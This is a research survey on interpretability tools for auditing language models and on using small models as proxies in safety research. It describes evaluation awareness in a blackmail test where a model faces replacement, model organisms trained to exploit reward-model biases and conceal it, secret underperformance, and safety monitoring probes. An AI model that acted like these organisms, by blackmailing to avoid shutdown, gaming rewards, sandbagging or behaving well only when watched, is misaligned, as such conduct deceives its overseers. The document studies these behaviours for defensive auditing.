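Evaluation awareness matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but an NLA explanation contained the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

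To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader flagged any of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

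A single flagged explanation among 50 tokens is enough to flag a transcript, so the measure is sensitive to errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The real conversations suggest the error rate is lower than that. A harder problem is that the verbalizer is itself a copy of Opus 4.6 and might recognise a famous benchmark from traces of the prompt even if the original model had not. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test it gave a lower rate than the model's own written statements, because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long reply.

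The researchers therefore checked the measure by having Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to resemble ordinary requests, which should lower awareness. Measured awareness fell or stayed level on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

They also steered Opus 4.6. At every layer, they subtracted activations on a matched control prompt from activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then added the resulting vectors back while the model ran. At a strength of 1, the added vector was as long as a typical activation at the middle layer. On all six tests, a strength of 0.1 raised measured awareness and a strength of −0.1 lowered it, and the model generally stayed coherent. Armstrong and colleagues needed strengths of 0.1 to 0.8 for refusal, but they steered at a single layer. In a model with 50 layers, 50 aligned vectors of strength 0.1 would add up to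 five times the length of a typical middle-layer activation.

The steering result is weaker evidence for the measure than the result from the rewritten prompts. The researchers added a vector for "this is a test" and then ran the NLA on activations that contained it, so its explanations could have changed even if the model's conclusion had not.

Changes in behaviour are more informative. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness led to more misbehaviour in some tests. Anthropic's later paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" can bring out malicious tendencies that the model otherwise concealed. We would expect this if the model behaved better because it had recognised the test. But any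 strong intervention can disrupt good behaviour, so random pushes to the activations are again needed for comparison.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* singled out evaluation awareness as a case where steering might fail in capable models. Steering had not failed there in Opus 4.6. During the audit before that model's release, Anthropic applied negative steering on nine alignment tests. In six, the model showed almost no evaluation awareness even before steering. In the other three, both the awareness it expressed in writing and the awareness measured by NLA fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

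### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on a model organism made from Claude Haiku 3.5. It had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score replies during training, share 52 biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide this. An AI auditor without access to the training data had to discover that the organism was knowingly exploiting reward-model biases. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had a sparse autoencoder.

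Although both tools trained on generic text, the comparison favours the NLA because it began as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained what the organism had learned from the invented documents. Some of its success may come from those weights instead of the activations it read. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits.

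### The J-lens

The logit lens is an older way to read activations as words. It applies the model's output layer directly to an activation from the middle of the network and lists the words with the highest scores. It often fails in earlier layers, which may store a concept along a different direction from the one the output layer reads.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do to an activation. For layer ℓ, Anthropic's researchers calculated

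J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token t changes the final activation at token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. The lens then applies the output matrix W_U to J_ℓh, after the usual rescaling:

word probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Suppose a toy model's output layer scores "yes" by the first coordinate and "no" by the second, and its later layers rotate every activation by 90 degrees. An activation of (1, 0) in a middle layer becomes (0, 1) at the end, so the model answers "no". The logit lens applies the output layer directly to (1, 0), which gives "yes", while the J-lens rotates the activation first and correctly gives "no".

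In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens picked out concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, when the model counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared at intermediate layers. In another model, which Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

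The researchers also tested whether these representations affect behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations that training had added largely undid the improvement. The representations they found with the lens were therefore ones the model used, at least in that experiment.

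Results on small models are mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared J-Lens with the logit lens on models with about 100 million and 350 million parameters. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. More data and further tuning did not change the outcome.

By contrast, Elie's *J-space, open models* found, in models as small as Qwen3-1.7B, some of the structure Anthropic had described. An AI agent ran most of these experiments and wrote up the results. Comparing the lens directions across layers revealed an early block, a long middle block and a short final one. The middle block is the part Anthropic likens to a workspace, where the model holds concepts for later use.

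Elie's tests also weaken one reading of that comparison. In 128-token passages, a push in the middle block seemed to keep affecting the output almost undiminished over long distances. Its effect 96 tokens later was 56% of its effect 12 tokens later. In 4,096-token passages, the figure was only 26% and the effect kept fading at greater distances, so much of the apparent persistence came from the short passages.

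The geometry of the lens directions was also similar across models. Elie compared the directions for 4,096 common words at matching depths in different trained models and found a CKA of about 0.5 to 0.7. Because these directions have an effective dimension of 200 to 600, the chance level is only 0.05 to 0.15 under the formula from Shi, Han and colleagues. This supports a shared structure but does not show that a particular safety concept has the same role in each model.

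*Jacobian Lens* provides ready-made lenses for open models, which makes independent tests possible. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reproduced some of Anthropic's findings on one open-weight model (in commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), so the method does work outside Claude. Its failure on GPT-2 could reflect that model's size, its age or the way the test scored the lenses.

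### Asking a model about itself

A model may be able to report on its own activations without a separate tool. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested this by adding the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model had to report the injection before it wrote anything about the concept, because the added vector alone could make it mention the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept in about 20% of trials. Versions without chat training could not do this reliably, so size alone did not produce the ability.

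In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report behaviours they had picked up in fine-tuning. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each version describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to other fine-tuned versions of the same model whose behaviour the auditor doesn't know.

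This work includes the clearest size comparison for any of the newer methods. With an adapter trained on the same kinds of behaviour, Qwen3 models described new examples of those kinds 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate was below 10% at every size and did not increase in larger models.

The number and choice of behaviours in the training data also mattered. With Qwen3-14B, going from one kind of behaviour to seven raised the rate from 20.5% to 64.4%. The gain was much smaller on AuditBench, a collection of models trained to hide unfamiliar behaviours, where the rate rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. On one group of AuditBench behaviours, adapters for Llama 3.3 70B averaged 40.5% without harmless role-play in their training data and 25.6% with it.

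Shenoy and colleagues consider increased model size their most important improvement on an earlier method. In a discussion of *Activation Oracles*, a researcher involved in follow-up work on that earlier method had guessed that more varied data mattered most. Both clearly help, but the size comparison only covers models up to 14 billion parameters.

An AI auditor using the adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, with ten guesses per model, identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of AuditBench cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. The adapter did less well at finding deeper motives. On an open copy of the model organism that exploits reward-model biases, it revealed 16 of 52 biases, up from 2 without it, but never the aim of scoring well with the reward model.

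False alarms are common. In two models that secretly underperformed, 33.0% of replies mentioned underperforming, but so did 15.8% of replies from models with other faults. Treating a mention in a single reply as a sign of secret underperformance gives a balanced accuracy of only 0.59. Shenoy and colleagues released their adapters, models and data, so these results can be checked in full, unlike the Claude results.

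### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles by inserting activations into the first layer of a copy of the model and asking questions with known answers. The training questions covered hidden system prompts, simple classifications such as positive or negative sentiment, and the text before or after a token.

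The oracles then worked on models that were not used to train them. In one test, a fine-tuned model gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and the oracle had to name the word from the model's activations. Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such audits. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, increasing the amount and variety of training data improved the results. The study did not isolate the effect of model size.

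*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, presented in 2026, is much less encouraging about the released Qwen3 oracles. About half of the answers in one test were vague. Some correct answers did not require a deep reading of the activations, because oracles learn to reconstruct nearby words and can paraphrase them. An oracle may also have learned the answer in training. On subjects censored in China, the Qwen3 oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations.

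The critique therefore included tests in which nearby words could not help the oracle. In one, the model worked on either a complete puzzle or one with missing information, and the oracle read the same neutral phrase in both cases. The oracle gave the same answer for 53 of 54 phrases. It also failed to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, repeating numbers such as 10 and 12 regardless of the problem. It did detect a weak steering vector before the model's text changed, but that task is much closer to reading an activation's plain content.

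The task in the original audits was to recover a secret word or a broad topic that was prominent in the activations, while the task in the critique was to explain why a model was confused or what it was about to conclude. This difference in tasks can explain much of the disagreement without any difference in model size. Better training has not yet closed the gap, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes its own capability gains as marginal.

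Another weakness is that oracles do significantly worse when the model they start from already has the hidden behaviour, a finding by Fornasiere and colleagues described in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). The original oracles started from a clean model and read activations from a version with the behaviour. Introspection adapters have the same problem. For two hidden behaviours, Fornasiere and colleagues reported 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, but only 8% and 10% when it was there from the start. A developer auditing a new frontier model may not have a clean version to start from. An early training checkpoint might work, but they did not test that.

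Some of the small oracles' faults reappeared in Opus 4.6. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned its NLA into an oracle, rewording a question could shift scores by 10%, and the oracle sometimes gave confident but made-up explanations. They trained it on a single narrow set of questions, so better training might help. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has since extended the method in *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, dated August 2026 on its *Research* page. The controls in the critique matter more at that size, because a stronger oracle can also guess more from nearby words and from information learned in training.

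### Character directions

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and used a difference in means to find vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The vectors could be used to detect character changes during fine-tuning. Adding the vector for a bad trait during training also helped keep the model from acquiring that trait, apparently because the vector already supplied the change that the training data encouraged.

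Christina Lu and colleagues later found a related direction, running from the usual assistant towards other characters, in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The closest result from a large commercial model is the toxic persona feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. This finding does not show that developers use persona vectors in the models they sell.

### Probes in everyday use

Some developers run probes on their production models, mainly to catch misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests about cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

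Averaging token scores can cause this. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score 0. In a 200-token prompt the average is 0.5, but in a 100,000-token prompt it is 0.001, far below any threshold set on short prompts. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but each extra harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. The researchers designed probes that handled long prompts better, but found that they also needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as long conversations and attempts to evade detection. Combining the probes with a language model acting as a classifier gave the best accuracy for its cost, and Google has used the findings in Gemini.

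Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also describes a system that combines linear probes with larger classifiers. Checks that need little compute screen every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that needs more. The full system used a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

OpenAI uses much more compute for monitoring. According to the newsletter The Signal (2026), its activation classifiers use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. Simple linear probes could hardly need that much. On Kimi K3, a linear probe needs 7,168 multiplications per token, less than a ten-millionth of the model's own computation. OpenAI may be using far larger classifiers, or running conversations through a model again to obtain the activations.

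These systems are good evidence that activation classifiers can work in frontier models. Developers can label many examples of requests for help with a cyberattack because the request is visible in the text. But classifiers may not work as well for hidden goals, where getting labels is the main difficulty.

### Size, training or choice of examples

Published size comparisons for the newer methods are few:

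| Method | Comparison between models | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | Three Claude models, with different training budgets | Code and NLAs for open models |
| J-lens | Separate tests on Claude, GPT-2 and Qwen3 | Lenses for open models |
| Introspection adapters | Qwen3 at 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, with the same kinds of training data | Adapters, models and data |
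| Activation oracles, original study | Four models, with varied training data | Oracles for Qwen3 |

The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the NLAs, but it did best on four of five tests of how informative its explanations were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against attributing this to model size, because they chose the training settings separately for each model. They also raised the FVE of an NLA for Gemma 3 27B to 0.71, within the range of the Claude models' NLAs, so good reconstruction does not require a frontier-scale model.

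Better explanations on a larger model could also come from a more capable reader, the model that explains the activations. An NLA or oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a larger model usually gets a larger reader. That reader writes more clearly and guesses better, even if the activations are no easier to interpret. A fair test would use the same strong reader for small and large models, with a learned map from each model's activations into the reader's residual stream. It should include, as a control, a version of the reader that sees the surrounding text but no activations.

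The choice of examples can add to the impression. Many of the published NLA and J-lens results are case studies from audits of Claude, where researchers wanted to explain something odd they had found. These studies show that the tools can produce useful ideas, but they don't give a success rate to compare with a small model's.

The J-lens would be the easiest of these methods to test fairly, because it has no trained reader that improves with size. Researchers could choose the concepts and prompts in advance, then fit the lens to every model in the Qwen3.5 family. A well-equipped outside group could also extend the test to a trillion-parameter model, since Goodfire ran its interpretability tools on one, Kimi K2 Thinking, in a single night.

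## The case for and against small models as stand-ins in safety research

Few outside groups can afford to test a trillion-parameter model, so most safety research will continue to use small models as proxies. Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what researchers want to learn. An experiment on a small model can show that something is possible but still provide little evidence of how often it happens in a model a hundred times larger.

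### Arguments for small models

One argument for small models is that most ideas in safety research fail, so researchers need to try many of them and should do most of this searching on small models, where a given budget pays for far more experiments. The blog post *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* predicts that this argument will get stronger once AI systems do the research, because labour will then be cheap and computing power scarce.

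In the post's example, an AI researcher needs only 1,000 forward passes (single runs of a model) to set up an experiment that takes a million. It would be worth using 10,000 of the researcher's passes to find an equally valuable experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute per pass. If the original experiment's model needed as much compute per pass as the researcher, the total would fall from about a million passes to the equivalent of 20,000.

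The case for small models is weakest where it assumes that an experiment on a small model is as valuable as one on a large model. Running the small experiment a hundred times cuts the random error to a tenth, but it doesn't remove any systematic difference between small and large models.

Small models also allow controlled experiments. To find out what causes a behaviour, researchers need to train two models that differ in only one respect, which almost nobody can afford to do at frontier scale. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the effect they want to measure as

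τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe for training a model, y is the outcome, a is a change to the recipe and ∅ means no change. E is the average over the random variation in training. Researchers could compare existing models instead of training new ones, but newer models differ from older ones in data, architecture and much else, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

A controlled experiment on a small model avoids that problem, but it measures τ for the small model's recipe. König and colleagues point out that experiments on proxies alone cannot establish whether the result extends to a larger model.

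A third argument is that if an effect changes smoothly with model size, measurements on several small models should predict how strong it will be in a large one. Such extrapolation works well for a model's average error in predicting text. According to König and colleagues, one team accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute.

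There is now similar evidence for probes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models (models without chat training) from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. When they fitted scaling laws to the smallest models in a family, the laws predicted the next larger model's probe error (1 − AUROC) to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

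That would help a developer decide how many examples to label, but it only forecasts one step up in size. The forecast is also less useful when the probe is very good. An error of 0.02 hardly matters if the predicted AUROC is 0.80. But if the prediction is 0.97, the true value could be 0.95 or 0.99, and a probe at 0.95 makes five times as many ranking mistakes as one at 0.99.

Evidence from studies of training data is mixed. *Small-to-Large Generalization* finds that changes in training data generally have highly correlated effects on the predictions of small and large language models. But *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) finds that smaller models are much noisier guides to a larger model's reasoning scores and occasionally point in the wrong direction. A small model can therefore be a reliable proxy for some outcomes but misleading for others, even when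 the training data are the same.

Researchers can also be more confident that weak models are not scheming, an advantage that would remain even if computing power were free. Tests with model organisms often compare the organism with an unmodified copy, and the comparison is invalid if that copy is already secretly misaligned. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* therefore expects researchers to keep using weaker, trusted models for such tests. It also accepts that the usual objection, that today's models are too different from the dangerous ones, is "mostly right". A method that succeeds in these tests still has to work on the stronger models that researchers cannot trust.

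Finally, small models can show that something is possible. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls findings from small models "possibility proofs", on the grounds that larger models should be able to do whatever smaller ones can. This argument is reasonable for abilities but much weaker for flaws, which a larger model may not share, and for methods, since a larger model may represent the same ability in a way that a probe developed on the smaller model misses.

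### Arguments against them

A method developed on small models may fit them too closely. It can then appear to fail on a larger model, even though it would work there with a different layer, steering strength or type of probe, as may have happened with linear probes on Kimi K3.

Researchers disagree about whether testing on small models more often makes a method look better or worse than it would on large ones. Some point to the many small-model results that have not generalised to large models, others to the cleaner results that newer methods seem to give on Claude. Either way, it helps to repeat the whole procedure on the larger model, including the choice of layer and strength, instead of reusing the small model's settings.

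Researchers also tend to study models that are cheap to run and already have tools available, and these may not resemble the models that matter most for safety. Cooney and colleagues note that the model organisms in earlier lie-detection tests were mostly built on Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models without reasoning. Sharing a few popular models lets researchers compare methods and check one another's results, but if one of those models has an unusual weakness, it will affect many studies.

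Choosing models and tools for convenience can also undermine a comparison of model sizes. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, with Gemma 2 9B, using ready-made sparse autoencoders for both. A given text activated about 1% of the autoencoder's features in GPT-2 and 7% to 38% in Gemma. The two models come from different companies and were released years apart, and the share of active features depends heavily on how the autoencoder was trained, so the comparison cannot show whether size contributed to the difference.

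### Better proxies or more capable models

Some researchers have responded by proposing better proxies. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want regulators to require companies to release a small "analog" of each frontier model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, train on the same data and then on the large model's outputs, and be released one to three months later. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759.

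The analog of a model the size of Kimi K3 would have 14 to 140 billion parameters, so it would cost more than that estimate. It would still be a much better proxy for a closed model than anything outsiders have now, because the shared data would remove one of the main differences between small and large models.

The evidence for the proposal is weaker than its claim that safety methods "reliably transfer" to much larger proprietary models. The steering experiments it describes used targets with no more than 8 billion parameters. Later work transferred refusal vectors to 70-billion-parameter models, but only when the map between models had been fitted on the right kinds of prompt. Outsiders given an analog can also test only the small model. To find out whether their results hold in the large one, they would need its developer to run the same tests, which the mandate as described does not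 require.

Other researchers prefer to work directly on more capable models. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was changing its approach partly because models had become "far more capable", which made new questions testable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on tasks with measurable results that bear on safety problems in today's models. These tasks are also proxies, but they stand in for a future safety problem rather than a larger model. For researchers outside the leading companies, following this advice would usually mean working with the strongest open-weight models they can afford.

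The best argument against using small models as stand-ins is that some behaviours appear only in capable models. König and colleagues note that researchers cannot study such a behaviour in proxies that are not capable enough to show it. The usual response is to deliberately train the behaviour into the small model, and the argument then depends on how realistic these "model organisms" are.

### How narrow training can flatter a method

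Model organisms usually learn from a narrow set of examples, and this can leave obvious marks on their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, then averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

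δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_organism,j − h_original,j)

The differences were related to the organism's training, even though the passages were not. Training only on sequences of numbers had given one organism a preference for cats. When the researchers added its difference vector while it wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke became one about "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained to do. Other agents could only chat with the organism and the original model:

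| Agent | Questions allowed | Found the general aim | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its training error by adding a constant "baking" signal to its activations, and it then also adds that signal when it processes other text. When Minder and colleagues replaced this part of the organisms' activations with the original model's, the organisms predicted their training documents less well. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text.

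Broader chat training left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that works on a narrowly trained model organism may therefore be detecting the subject of its training data, and could fail on a model that acquired a hidden goal during months of varied training. Testing the tool across model sizes would not reveal this problem, because the traces were readable from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and a method that relied on them could appear to work at every size.

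Adding 4,000 ordinary, unrelated documents to 40,000 narrow ones weakened the traces substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. But the extra text can also weaken the behaviour that researchers want to study. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces fastest, and it also learned the intended false facts less well.

### How missing beliefs can make a method look worse

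A model organism can also make a good lie detector score poorly if it does not believe what it is supposed to be hiding. Suppose researchers collect 100 denials from an organism and label them all as lies, but it holds the hidden belief in only 60 cases. A perfect detector would flag those 60 and none of the honest controls. Its measured balanced accuracy would be (0.60 + 1)/2, or 0.80, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it misses 40% of lies.

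This may have happened in earlier tests. Cooney and colleagues also checked whether earlier gender organisms acted on their supposed beliefs in new tasks. One organism supposed to believe that its user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. Another, supposed to believe that its user was a man, assumed a man only 49% of the time. Even a good organism would score below 100%, because the questions did not strictly require the belief, but the organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained acted on their beliefs more often.

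Both errors can affect the same organism. The traces might help a detector while the missing belief hurts it, so a middling score would not show how well it detects lies. Fixing one error can also make the other worse, since adding unrelated training data may remove the traces but weaken the belief. Cooney and colleagues addressed part of each problem by mixing trivia questions into their training data, mainly to preserve the models' general behaviour, and by checking the beliefs separately.

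Their organisms still differ from the models that worry safety researchers most. The organisms learned from replies written under a system prompt, so they may resemble models that are following instructions. A deployed model could learn to lie at any stage of training, and it might also face pressure to evade detectors, which these organisms did not face.

How much the imperfections of model organisms matter depends on how a lie detector will be used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will provide useful clues in a wider audit, from a "strong hope", that they will justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Results from these organisms can justify using a detector for clues, but not that degree of certainty about a frontier model.

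### What a small-model study should report

A study that uses small models to support a claim about large ones should report five things:

1. **Several sizes from one family.** Otherwise, differences in data or architecture can look like effects of size.
2. **Normalised interventions.** Researchers should set steering strength relative to the length of each model's activations and try a range of strengths.
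3. **Random controls.** A purely random vector may point in a direction that later layers barely use, which makes it too easy to beat. Minder and colleagues instead took the difference between the model's activations at two random tokens of chat data. Scaled to the same length as the steering vector, such differences would make a stricter control.
4. **A larger model held out of the analysis.** The researchers should make all their choices on the smaller models first.
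5. **A prediction made in advance.** It should include a number and say what result would count as a failure.

In a hypothetical study of evaluation awareness, a team finds a direction in Qwen3.5-9B's activations that represents "this is a test" and subtracts it while the model takes a set of alignment tests. Misbehaviour rises from 10% to 22%. The team concludes that frontier developers should subtract the same kind of direction before testing their models.

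This study meets none of the five conditions. It used one model and one strength, and any disruption of the activations might have increased misbehaviour. The team therefore repeats the work on four sizes, finding the direction separately in each and setting the strength to a tenth of the typical activation length after trying a range. It also steers with control vectors of the same length. From these results it predicts the effect in Qwen3.5-397B, and only then tests that model. Each rate comes from 1,000 replies:

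| Model | Misbehaviour with control vectors | Misbehaviour with the test direction subtracted | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | 26% | 1.2 times |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17% | 24% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 22% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9% | 20% | 2.5 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B (held out) | 6% | 11% | 1.9 times |

In the 9B model, the control vectors alone raised misbehaviour from 10% to 12%, so disruption accounts for a small part of the original result. Across the first four models, the increase in the odds grows by about 21% with each doubling in size. Extending that trend to 397 billion parameters gives a predicted 5.5-fold increase in the odds, or a misbehaviour rate of about 26%.

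The measured increase is only 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.7), so the prediction failed, although subtracting the direction still works in the largest model and works better than the controls. Without the held-out model, the team would have published a trend that overstated the effect almost threefold.

The team then notices that Qwen3.5-397B uses only 17 billion parameters per token. At that size the trend predicts an increase of 2.3 times, which is within the interval. Active parameter count may well be the better measure, but the team chose it after seeing the result, so it needs a new test. The team could use Qwen3.5-122B, which uses 10 billion parameters per token. The trend predicts an increase of 4.0 times for that model based on total parameters and 2.0 times based on active parameters. Even a successful prediction would cover only one model family, so the team would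 need to test at least one large model from another developer before recommending the method for frontier models in general.
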